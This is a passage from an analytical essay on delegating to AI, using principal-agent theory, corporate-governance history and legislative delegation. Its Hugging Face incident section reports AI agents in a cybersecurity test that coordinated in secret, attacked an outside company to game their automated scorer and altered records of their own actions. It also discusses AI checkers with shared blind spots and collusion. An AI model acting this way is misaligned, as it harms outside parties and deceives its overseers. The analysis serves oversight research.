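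In one example, an entrepreneur has sold her business and wants to invest €4 million, but she may have to pay a debt within a year. If she owes €0.2 million, the best of three portfolios keeps €1.2 million available for that year. If she owes €1.8 million, only the portfolio that keeps €2 million available would cover the debt. An AI system that doesn't know the amount receives the same information in both cases, so however intelligent it is, it can't guarantee the best choice in both without asking how much she may owe.

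Kurz and colleagues divide the total loss into parts caused by what the client failed to disclose, what the manager failed to translate into instructions, and what the system failed to carry out. They simulated eight decisions in which the system carried out its instructions correctly, so a developer who tested only for that would have found nothing wrong. Missing information about debts caused liquidity violations, and leaving out the manager's terms led to two choices that the firm lacked the capacity to deliver. Giving the system the wrong balance between the client's and manager's interests changed four more choices.

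The manager in the middle of the chain also has its own interests. With the intended balance of interests, the system chose a higher service tier than was best for the client in six of the eight decisions. These choices cost clients €1,178 to €2,264 and earned the manager €3,062 to €10,381. Kurz and colleagues want managers to write this trade-off into the instructions, where a reviewer can see it. Their cases are constructed, so they illustrate how such losses arise but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

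### Reports that travel back up

Principals also need to know what happened further down the chain. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C. A may be unable to monitor C, because A has no contract with C and B may not want to reveal its supplier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A then monitors how well B monitors C, perhaps by relying on an outside body that certifies B's methods. Liability follows the contracts, so A claims its losses from B, and B claims from C.

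Human subcontracting works like this, and there B usually has property and a reputation to lose. An AI agent that owns nothing can't compensate anyone, so any claim for compensation ultimately has to be made against a company. B also has a reason to describe C's work as good in its report, because B answers for C's mistakes.

The Google DeepMind researchers also worry about what they call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, this includes almost anything that doesn't trigger their safety training, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents in the chain before one questions it. The researchers want agents to notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous in context, and then to challenge it or ask a human to confirm it.

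A long chain can also leave nobody clearly accountable for the result, since nobody can reasonably expect a user to check on sub-agents several links away. The researchers suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Asking keeps people involved, but overseers who get too many requests may start approving them out of habit. The researchers also warn against putting a person in the chain mainly to take the blame. That person would keep formal authority over decisions that AI systems were really making, which is much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for society as a whole.

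### Supervisors who collude

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole asked what happens if a supervisor makes a private deal with the agent he supervises. In his model, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to keep from the principal. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

In a simplified example, a principal hires a contractor for a job that is equally likely to be easy, costing him 10, or hard, costing him 30. Only the contractor knows which. To be sure that the job gets done, she pays 30, which gives him a rent of 20 when the job is easy. She then hires an inspector, who finds proof that the job is easy in half of the easy cases. When the inspector shows her this proof, she pays the contractor only 10. If the inspector is honest, her average payment to the contractor falls from 30 to 25.

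But the contractor would pay up to 20 to keep the proof hidden. The principal can prevent this by giving the inspector a reward at least as large as the bribe is worth to him. If a bribe of 20 is worth the full 20 to him, the reward uses up everything she saves. Bribes are usually worth less than that, because people have to disguise them and may get caught. If this one is worth 12, she pays the contractor 10 and the inspector 12 in a quarter of cases, and pays the contractor 30 in the rest, for an average of 28. An honest inspector would have saved her 5, so the threat of collusion costs her 3, even though nobody ever pays a bribe.

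If the inspector had savings and didn't mind risk, the principal could recover the reward by lowering his salary. But Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk, so this arrangement is expensive. Tirole found that the principal loses nothing by using only contracts that leave no reason to collude. She can also reduce the amount at stake, for instance by offering less for jobs the contractor calls hard and accepting that some won't get done.

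AI checkers fit this theory badly. If a checker has no use for money, the principal cannot pay it to be honest, though nobody can bribe it either. It might still keep quiet because it shares the aims of the system it is checking. That system would then not need to offer a bribe, so the principal would have none to outbid.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

Checkers can also fail together without colluding or sharing a goal. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, only 0.1 percent of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss the same 10 percent, and the second and third will catch nothing that the first missed.

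Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If all three checkers miss a share s of faults because of a common blind spot, and each independently misses a share p of the others, the share that gets past all of them is

s + (1 − s)p³.

| Part of each checker's misses due to the common blind spot | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

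Even a small overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. If one tenth of each checker's misses are shared by all three, about 11 times as many faults get through as when the checkers are independent. Adding a hundred more checkers of the same kind would still leave 1 percent of faults undetected.

The share of faults that get through also depends on how the principal combines the checkers' verdicts. One method in *Intelligent AI Delegation* has several agents judge the work and rewards those who agree with the majority. If two of three checkers are copies of each other, the majority will pass the 10 percent of faults that the copies miss. The third checker would catch nine tenths of those faults but lose its reward each time. If one objection were enough to stop the work, only 1 percent of faults would get through, though there would be more false alarms.

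A company that plants mistakes to test its human reviewers can also use them to measure how often two AI checkers miss the same mistakes. If each checker misses 10 percent of 1,000 planted mistakes, two independent checkers should both miss about 10, while two copies of the same checker would both miss about 100. Buying the second checker from another developer should reduce the overlap, although models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same mistakes.

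### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

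ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be solved in the intended way. An agent given one of these could pass only by fooling the automated scorer, and the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the discussion on the board, according to the Russian technology magazine Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026).

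The agents built a chain of delegation that no human had asked for. About ten hours after starting the board, one agent passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

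The people in charge had earlier chances to step in. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI erased the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

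The incident is weaker evidence about the AI systems the public uses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous cyber activity for the test. Wijk and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's claim, but they think these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

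### What collusion theory anticipates

An economist who knew the set-up could have predicted some of what happened. The agents with impossible tasks all stood to gain from a way to fool the scorer, and once they could communicate, they could share the work of finding one. Some agents also tried to control the evidence, like the contractor who pays the inspector to hide proof. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent altered parts of them, though only in small tests.

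People who make secret deals can't ask a court to enforce them, so they need other ways to establish trust. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Agents also weighed the risks to themselves. One agent prepared an experiment that would have given the others information about the scorer, then cancelled it because running it might have made that agent's own task fail.

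Other features are harder to explain with Tirole's model, in which a supervisor agrees to hide evidence. The scorer made no such agreement, and the agents misunderstood how it worked. They believed it would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, but OpenAI hadn't set it up to do that. They could have passed with the answers they already had. In the standard model agents know the rules, and if these agents had known them, they would have had no reason to attack anybody.

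We would also expect compensation under the theory, but Wijk and colleagues found only a few trades. Agents often ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would teach the others something. "Recruiters" pressed agents with little budget left to volunteer. These agents had little to lose, so their sacrifices were often small. But some agents also set up experiments whose results would arrive only after they had finished, too late to benefit them.

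One plausible reason is that about 95 percent of the agents were copies of the same model. A bribe is necessary when a supervisor and an agent have different goals, but copies may have much the same goals from the start. Wijk and colleagues mention another possibility, that the agents treated one another's assignments as instructions. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. On this explanation, the incident would be partly a case of agents obeying instructions they should not have followed.

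Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, points out that at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. According to the explanatory website *The Hugging Face Incident*, three agents considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

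In a group of 1,200 people, somebody would probably have talked, as in the earlier example of 50 employees who knew about an illegal plan. But that example assumed that people decide independently, which copies of one model don't do, so a principal can't rely on large numbers of copies to produce a whistleblower. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since employees usually know whom to tell and these agents may not have known.

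TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's planned remedies include stricter isolation, less internet access and more monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. Isolation directly hinders collusion, but OpenAI had believed these agents were already isolated. Tirole's other remedy, reducing what agents can gain by colluding, may be more promising. If an agent could have earned full marks by correctly reporting that its task was impossible, it would have had much less reason to fool the scorer.

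### Investigating AI with AI

The investigators then had to delegate as well. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If the records averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each record and about 65 working years for all of them.

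Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed several layers of sub-agents. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, so checking samples by hand was difficult. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also think the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

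The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it was more lenient, suggesting that since other agents on the message board had approved the change, the first might have overstated the problem.

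Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying, but admit they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied elsewhere. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that to change.

A checker that colludes with the offending model and one that innocently shares its viewpoint can give the principal the same misleading report. Rewarding honesty might work on the first checker if it valued rewards, but not on the second, whose error is unintentional. Using another company's model would have reduced both risks, but OpenAI would then probably have had to let a competitor's system read confidential records of its most capable research model.

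## Shareholders and managers as a precedent for owners without control

Shareholders in large companies have long relied on managers as agents whose work they can't fully check. Most shareholders have no real say in how managers run the business, yet they receive dividends and can sell their shares. If owners can lose control of companies and stay rich, perhaps people can leave most decisions to AI and still live well on the income it generates.

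### How shareholders lost control

The best-known account of this change is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They argued that the largest American companies no longer had dominant owners, and that shareholders' interests now came second to the will of a controlling group of managers.

Their figures came largely from an earlier article, Means (1931), *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. The article distinguishes owning a business (having an interest in how it does) from controlling it (having power over it) and managing it (taking the actions). For example, a child who inherits a business owns it, but the child's guardian controls it.

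For practical purposes, whoever can choose the board of directors controls the company. Shareholders elected the board, but somebody with few shares could only ignore the election, attend the annual meeting, where her vote would count for almost nothing, or sign a proxy. A proxy gave her vote to a committee that the existing management had chosen. The committee then elected the directors, so managers could virtually pick their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope chooses the cardinals and the cardinals choose the next pope.

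Shareholders sometimes revolted. In 1929 a minority group expelled the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who were reportedly unpopular for trying to turn customers into vegetarians. But Means compared most shareholders in such a fight to a populace that supports a palace revolution, because they could help replace the people in charge but then went back to having no control.

In other companies, the person in control owned very little of the capital. Someone who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, controls B with about a quarter of its capital. Adding a third company to this pyramid reduces the share to about an eighth. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight large railways with more than $2 billion in assets after investing less than $20 million.

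### How many companies had no owner in control

Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. Together they held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

| Who ultimately had control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| Somebody using a legal device, such as a pyramid or non-voting shares | 21% | 22% |
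| Owners of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Owners of a majority | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver, after insolvency | 1% | negligible |

Means admitted that many of these figures rested on careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two thirds of the companies, and relied on newspaper reports and "street knowledge" for many of the others. He drew the line between minority control and management control at roughly 20 percent of the votes. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that only 21 of the companies classed as management-controlled clearly met this test. Berle and Means presumed that managers controlled some of the others, and included some because their main shareholder was itself management-controlled.

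A government committee studied the 200 largest companies again in 1940 and found a centre of control in all but 31 percent of them. The economist Robert Gordon then reanalysed its data, leaving out 24 companies that other companies owned or controlled. He concluded that probably fewer than a third of the rest had a small, compact group that controlled the company through its own shares. The two readings differ partly because the committee often counted several families with separate holdings as one controlling group.

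Later researchers also disagreed, and much of the disagreement was about how many shares give somebody control. These are some of the results that Cheffins and Bank collect:

| Companies | Year of data | Holding that counted as control | Companies without such an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 largest non-financial | 1963 | 10% | 85% |
| 488 of the 500 largest industrial | 1965 | 10% | 67% |
| 200 largest manufacturers | 1965 | 5% and a seat on the board, or other strong evidence | 40% |
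| 597 large companies, mostly industrial | 1970 | 5%, held by one party or by the managers together | 15% |
| 500 largest listed | 1996 | 10% | 61% |
| 500 largest listed | 1996 | 20% | 86% |

Cheffins and Bank conclude that American companies never fully separated ownership from control, but that a typical very large company has no dominant shareholder. The precedent is less reassuring for AI because small shareholders in many companies did well alongside a family or another large investor who had good reason to watch the managers. Their experience isn't clear evidence of what happens when nobody watches the managers.

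### Investors who expect managers to overspend

Berle and Means presented shareholders as the losers from the separation of ownership and control. Jensen and Meckling argued that when a founder sells shares to outsiders, the founder bears the loss.

Suppose a manager owns all of a company worth 1,000. Lavish offices would cost the company 100 and are worth 30 to him, so as sole owner he does without them. If he sells 90 percent of the shares and stays on as manager, he bears only 10 percent of the cost. He now buys the offices because he gains 30 and loses 10, and the company's value falls to 900.

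Investors who foresee this will pay only 810 for their 90 percent. The founder ends up with 810 in cash, shares worth 90, and offices worth 30 to him, a total of 930. If he could have convinced investors he would do without the offices, he would have had 1,000. He would therefore pay up to 70 for a guarantee that investors would believe, such as strict limits on expenses. Jensen and Meckling use this reasoning to explain why managers hire independent auditors and why companies would publish accounts voluntarily.

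They doubt that lavish spending is the most important conflict. A manager who owns less of the company also has less reason to look for profitable new ventures, which take effort and may require him to learn about unfamiliar technology. If investors expect this, they can allow for it in the price too.

The lower price protects investors only against what they foresee when they buy. If the founder later finds another way to spend 100 on himself, the investors who paid 810 will lose 90. Workers and citizens facing the spread of AI are mostly in the same position as these investors. They chose careers and came to depend on institutions before capable AI existed, and nobody compensated them for the risk.

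The shares in Jensen and Meckling's model carry no votes, so the model can't be used to estimate what control is worth to an investor. They left that question to a future paper.

### Boards that approve what managers propose

Directors are supposed to protect shareholders once they have bought their shares. Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that in large companies, partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, the people who make decisions often don't bear most of the financial risk. They argued that these organisations survive partly because they divide up each decision. For example, managers propose a new factory and build it, while the board approves the plan beforehand and checks the results.

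Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, set aside the idea that a large company has owners in any meaningful sense and treated management and risk-bearing as separate services. On this view, shareholders needn't feel deprived of control, because they are paid to bear risk and managers to manage. The description fits someone who buys shares in a company she knows she won't run, but it fits less well for a worker or citizen who bears the risks of AI without having agreed to.

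A seat on the board doesn't guarantee control. A congressional study of 650 companies found that in the 1960s, 49 large American banks had representatives on the boards of nearly three fifths of them. But in a 1981 book that Cheffins and Bank cite, Edward Herman argued that top managers nearly always invited these bankers to join, and that the bankers had almost no control. Cheffins and Bank also point to the collapse in the value of Lehman Brothers, AIG and other financial companies as evidence that managers' accountability can still have major gaps.

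AI could further weaken boards without changing their formal powers, because directors who consult the same model as the managers may miss any problem the model fails to detect.

### Takeovers and activist investors

Shareholders who can't influence the managers can sell their shares to somebody who will replace those managers. Dispersed ownership makes this easier. In 1902 the *New York Times* remarked that it wasn't very difficult to buy control of a railway when its shares were "lying about" with investors who had no attachment to control.

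Suppose a company would be worth 1,000 under the best available managers, and the present ones waste 200, so its shares trade for 800. If a takeover costs 150 in fees and legal battles, a buyer can pay 800, replace the managers and gain 50. Managers who know this have a reason to keep waste below 150, so the threat limits waste even if no takeover happens.

Managers can raise that limit. If directors serve staggered three-year terms, a buyer may have to wait years to replace most of the board. If the wait raises the cost of a takeover to 300, managers can safely waste twice as much.

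An activist fund buys a smaller stake and campaigns for changes. Suppose a campaign costs $4 million and would raise a company's value by $100 million. A shareholder with 0.01 percent of the shares would gain $10,000, so she won't pay for the campaign. A fund with 6 percent would gain $6 million, enough to cover the cost. The other shareholders would also gain, without paying anything.

Goshen and Squire (2017), in *Principal Costs*, accept that hostile buyers and activist funds help keep managers in check, but note that these investors sometimes mistakenly target managers who are doing a good job. They also report that careful studies have found no consistent relationship between shareholders' power and companies' financial performance. This is evidence against the idea that giving shareholders more power always benefits them, though it doesn't mean that companies would do as well if shareholders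 had no power.

Takeovers and campaigns also depend on disclosure, since an outsider has to know something about the company and who owns it. American rules from 1935 required large listed companies to report how many shares directors, officers and owners of 10 percent or more held. In 1977, regulators lowered the threshold for outside investors to 5 percent in one kind of report. The journalist Walter Lippmann had called the divorce of managers from ownership "an astounding change" in 1914. Well-informed people had therefore noticed the problem about twenty years before the first of these rules, and people may have less time than that to respond to AI.

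### Funds that own shares for other people

Many people now own shares through funds, which adds another layer of delegation. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurance companies owned 18 percent of American corporate shares in 1970 and 47 percent in 2008, according to Cheffins and Bank. A few large funds can coordinate more easily than thousands of individuals, so the shift to funds could have given shareholders back some of their control.

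Whether it does depends on what the fund's managers gain from monitoring. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500 and competes largely on low fees. Suppose one owns 8 percent of the company in the activist example and charges its customers 0.1 percent of their holdings a year. The $4 million campaign would earn its customers $8 million, but the fund would collect only another $8,000 a year in fees. Rival index funds that own the same shares would benefit without spending anything. The fund therefore has little reason to run a campaign that would benefit its customers.

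Banks that managed shares for customers in the 1960s were in a similar position. In nearly a third of the companies in the congressional study, at least one of the 49 banks held 5 percent or more of the shares. When a company disappointed them, banks generally sold its shares rather than confront its managers. An index fund can't easily sell, because it has to own the companies in its index.

The legal scholar John Coffee argued in 1991 that some institutional investors are less accountable to their own "owners" than company managers are to shareholders. If so, adding a professional supervisor can leave the principal with two agents to monitor.

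Index funds can still be an excellent choice for savers. They charge little and spread each saver's money across hundreds of companies, so a single dishonest manager can't do a saver much harm. But if every investor relied on others to monitor managers, managers at every company could waste more money, and holding shares in many companies wouldn't protect anyone.

### Why owners give up control on purpose

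So far, giving up control has looked like the price of raising money. But a person who owns an entire company often hires somebody else to run it, although she doesn't need outside investors. Goshen and Squire explain this with principal costs, the losses that occur when investors exercise control themselves. Investors make honest mistakes because they lack expertise, information or talent, and they quarrel because they want different things. Managers also make mistakes and have conflicting interests, so somebody has to compare the two:

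| Yearly cost to the company | If investors decide | If managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 120 | 40 |
| Conflicts of interest | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 110 |

With these invented figures, investors should let managers decide. Counting only the managers' conflicts of interest gives a cost of 70 but leaves out the 80 saved because managers make fewer mistakes. At a company where the investors know the industry well and their mistakes cost only 50, their total falls to 80 and they should keep control.

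This fits Jensen's general approach. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), his central idea was that conflicting interests impose costs on organisations, and that different forms of organisation suit different activities because they affect those costs differently. But Jensen and Meckling's model leaves out principal costs, because everyone in it pursues their own interests without error and the investor can't influence the company's strategy.

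Goshen and Squire can also explain why investors accept limits on their power to dismiss managers. If investors sometimes dismiss good managers by mistake, their promise not to interfere can make the company more valuable. Investors in private equity funds typically commit their money for at least ten years and can't replace the managers. Google and Facebook went public under arrangements that left public investors unable to replace the directors.

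Carlier and Davidson found very few formal models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Goshen and Squire make the principal's incompetence part of their theory, though they don't provide such a model. An overseer who can't judge an AI system's work is a principal with high competence costs, and they would often advise her to stop trying to direct it.

The relationship between shareholders and managers separates the right to direct a business from the right to enforce the managers' duties. An investor can leave strategy to the managers and still sue if they steal from her. People could do something similar with AI by giving up decisions they make badly while keeping the power to inspect records, punish abuses and shut systems down. Using these enforcement powers also requires competence, because an investor has to be able to tell theft from an honest mistake.

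Better AI would strengthen the case for handing over control. Suppose AI managers in the example still cost 70 through conflicts of interest, but only 5 through mistakes. At a total of 75, even the investors who know the industry should now let them decide. Investors at every other company may reach the same conclusion, and as in the 100-firm example, none of them has to count the influence that employees and the public lose.

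Goshen and Squire want lawmakers to presume that companies choose suitable arrangements unless markets have clearly failed. That presumption is reasonable for investors who read the terms and can put their money elsewhere, but it is a poor guide for people who never agreed to the arrangement or no longer know enough to tell whether it suits them.

### What people would keep if AI took control

Shareholders who lost control kept a legal claim on profits. Someone who owns 1 percent of a company's shares gets 1 percent of the dividends, even if her vote has little effect. The people who own AI companies could keep that claim too, but most people depend on wages. If someone earns $50,000 a year in wages and $600 in dividends, and AI eliminates her job but triples her dividends, her income falls from $50,600 to $1,800 unless the government taxes the companies and gives her some of the money.

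Shareholders could also sell their shares. This protects them well against one bad company, because they can move their money to a better one before things get worse. It protects them much less if every large company relies on similar AI systems and investors become worried about all of them at once, because the remaining buyers will pay less. Citizens have even less protection, since they can't sell their place in a society and few can easily emigrate.

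Shareholders' claim on profits is only as reliable as the courts that enforce it. The child in Means's example can own a business safely because a court can stop a dishonest guardian. Armstrong's child kings had nobody above their regents, and lost their thrones. Jensen and Meckling acknowledged that the state enforces contracts through its police powers, and that later laws and court decisions can change the parties' rights and redistribute wealth. If judges and officials came to rely on AI they couldn't check, shareholders would no longer have an independent institution to turn to.

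A buyer who takes over a badly run company needs better managers. For most of the last century, plenty of people could do the job. If companies stop training people to manage, the buyer may only be able to replace one AI system with another. Competition between AI developers could still keep waste down, and shareholders would benefit, but no human would regain control over the company's decisions.

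AI could also give shareholders back some control. Small shareholders sign proxies or ignore elections because their votes matter too little to justify the time needed to study the proposals. An AI system could read every proposal and vote as its user would want, at almost no cost. If millions of people used such systems, managers would find it harder to choose their own successors.

That depends on people telling the system what they want. In 1931 shareholders handed their votes to a committee they hadn't selected, and many users might similarly never change a voting system's default settings. If one company's system then voted 30 percent of the shares in a large business, the company would exceed the 20 percent that Means usually treated as enough for control. The shareholders of the company running the system might also have little control over it.

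Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, stresses Berle and Means's warning that managers were becoming insulated from the public as well as from shareholders, with potentially serious consequences for American democracy. Jensen and Meckling's answer, that investors pay less for shares when they expect managers to overspend, doesn't address this warning, because the public doesn't set a price for being governed by powerful companies.

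In this wider form, the 1932 argument is quite close to that of Kulveit and colleagues. But the managers who gained control from shareholders still needed workers, so the public kept some influence, which it could lose to AI.

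## Whether those who delegate to AI later take authority back

Shareholders who have lost control of a company sometimes regain some of that control, for example when an activist fund forces out the managers. Legislatures are in a similar position with the government agencies they create. Political scientists have studied for decades when legislatures hand over authority, how they limit it and when they take it back.

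Theory supports two opposite predictions about whether people who delegate to AI later take authority back. They may withdraw authority from AI systems that disappoint them, or delegation may keep growing without anyone reversing it, even when the results are bad. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on something like the second prediction, because losses of influence that people regularly reversed wouldn't add up to much.

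### How legislatures decide what to delegate

A legislature can write a detailed law, or pass a vaguer one and let an agency fill in the details. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) compares this to a firm's choice between making a component and buying it. Writing the details takes time and expertise that members of Congress often lack, and it gives committees a chance to add favours for their own districts. Leaving the details to an agency risks a policy that Congress didn't want. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore expect Congress to delegate the work it does worst compared with the agency.

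Airline safety is a good candidate for delegation because it is technical, politicians get little credit when planes land safely, and Congress and the president want much the same thing. Tax law also takes a lot of expertise, but Congress writes it in great detail because members want to decide who gets the tax breaks.

The theory predicts that Congress will delegate more when the president's aims are close to its own (the ally principle) and on complex subjects, where it is less certain which policy would work (the uncertainty principle). The theory also predicts more delegation when the committee that would otherwise write the details is unrepresentative of Congress as a whole.

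Epstein and O'Halloran tested these predictions on 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and the early 1990s. They scored each law on how much discretion it gave the executive. For example, a law with 40 main provisions, 20 of which give authority to the executive, has a delegation ratio of 0.5. If it also contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint they looked for, such as spending limits or a right of appeal, they subtract half of that ratio, leaving a score of 0.25.

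The average score was only 0.18. Nine laws scored above 0.5, while 25 delegated nothing. When the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber of Congress, the score was about 0.04 lower. Scores were higher for complex subjects and unrepresentative committees, as predicted. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity partly by counting committee hearings, which is crude because committees also hold hearings to get attention.

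The discretion Congress gave agencies rose in the 1960s and was lower in the 1980s. The share of provisions that delegated authority stayed roughly constant throughout, but Congress attached more and more constraints. So when Congress wanted more control, it mostly added conditions and let the agencies keep the work. Half of the laws put a time limit on some of the authority they delegated.

This is good evidence that delegation isn't always permanent. But Congress was able to tighten its control partly because it could still legislate after delegating. The political scientists Huber and Shipan compared legislatures and found that politicians give bureaucrats less discretion when the legislature has more capacity or when politicians and bureaucrats disagree more about policy. They give more discretion when they have other ways to get the policies they want. If relying on AI reduces a legislature's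 capacity, their finding suggests it will delegate even more.

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that these principles have exceptions. When only a limited number of situations can arise, a principal doesn't always give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are slightly closer to its own, or when uncertainty is greater.

### Complaints instead of inspections

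A legislature has to notice a problem before it can decide to take authority back. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, for instance by holding hearings, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for the people affected to complain. Fire alarms take legislators much less effort, because interest groups already know the subject and are happy to report an agency that harms them.

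Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, can work for AI when people know that a decision has harmed them, but it gives a one-sided picture of the system's errors. If an AI system wrongly refuses 500 benefit claims and wrongly approves another 500, some of the people it refused will complain, but hardly any of those it approved will. Officials who rely on complaints will then make the system more generous, believing they have made it more accurate. Complaints are even less help with the loss of implicit influence, because each decision to replace people harms any one citizen very little.

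It is also hard to know what to conclude when nobody intervenes. Epstein and O'Halloran describe an argument by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran that an agency under perfect control can look the same from outside as an agency under no control. Legislators punish neither, in the first case because the threat of punishment keeps the agency in line, and in the second because they have given up. If a government has left an AI system in charge of something for ten years, the system may be doing the job well, or officials may no longer be able to tell whether it is.

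### Making delegation hard to reverse

Some principals delegate because they don't trust themselves. The best-known example is the central bank, which Kenneth Rogoff analysed in a 1985 article cited in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, 2000). A government may promise low inflation and then be tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Firms and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets inflation without a boom. The government can make its promise believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does and whom it can't easily overrule.

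The ally principle fails here, because the government gains from an agent whose aims differ from its own. A government might similarly let an AI system set pension ages or carbon prices so that ministers couldn't change them before an election. The arrangement would be worthless if ministers could cancel it whenever it became inconvenient. So a principal who can't take authority back hasn't always made a mistake. But central banks employ people who understand monetary policy, and legislatures can still change the laws that protect the banks.

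Politicians may also want to bind their successors. According to *Strategic Delegation?*, a study of American state legislators, earlier research argued that legislatures uncertain about the next election prefer to insulate government programmes, for instance by giving them to an independent agency.

In other cases nobody planned for delegation to be permanent. Suppose the House wants a policy of 3 on some scale, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8, and they agree on a law that aims at 5. The agency would like 9, but it sets the policy at 8 because the president will veto any law that changes it. The House and Senate both want to go back to 5, but they can't unless enough members vote to override the veto. *Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter on formal models of politics, calls the gap between what a legislature wanted and what it gets bureaucratic drift.

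An AI system doesn't need to plan any of this. If its decisions gradually shift in favor of one party with a veto, that party can block a correction. Time limits are a strong remedy because they require those who want the authority to continue, rather than those who want to end it, to win agreement. If the agency's authority expires after five years, the president needs the House and Senate to renew it, and they can insist on 5 as a condition. But they can credibly threaten to let the authority lapse only if someone else can do the work.

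### One rule that predicts both a retreat and a ratchet

The bias model can explain why some principals would take authority back while others wouldn't. In the repair-fund example, an AI system with full discretion always overspends by its bias b, so the city office's loss is b². Suppose the office also has staff who can estimate the right share themselves, and that the average squared error of their estimates is V. The office should then delegate as long as

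b² < V.

The ally principle follows from the left side of this rule, because an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's has a smaller b. The uncertainty principle follows from the right side, because staff make larger errors on harder subjects, which raises V. A more capable office has a smaller V and so delegates less, which fits what Huber and Shipan found about legislatures.

Suppose the system's bias is 0.1 and V is 0.02, so the staff are typically wrong by about 0.14. Delegating reduces the loss from 0.02 to 0.01, so the office delegates. After an incident, the office concludes that the system's bias is really 0.2. Whether it then takes authority back depends on what has happened to its staff.

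| Situation | Loss if the AI system decides | Loss if the staff decide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.01 | 0.02 | Delegate |
| After the incident, with skills intact | 0.04 | 0.02 | Take authority back |
| After the incident, with faded skills | 0.04 | 0.08 | Keep delegating |

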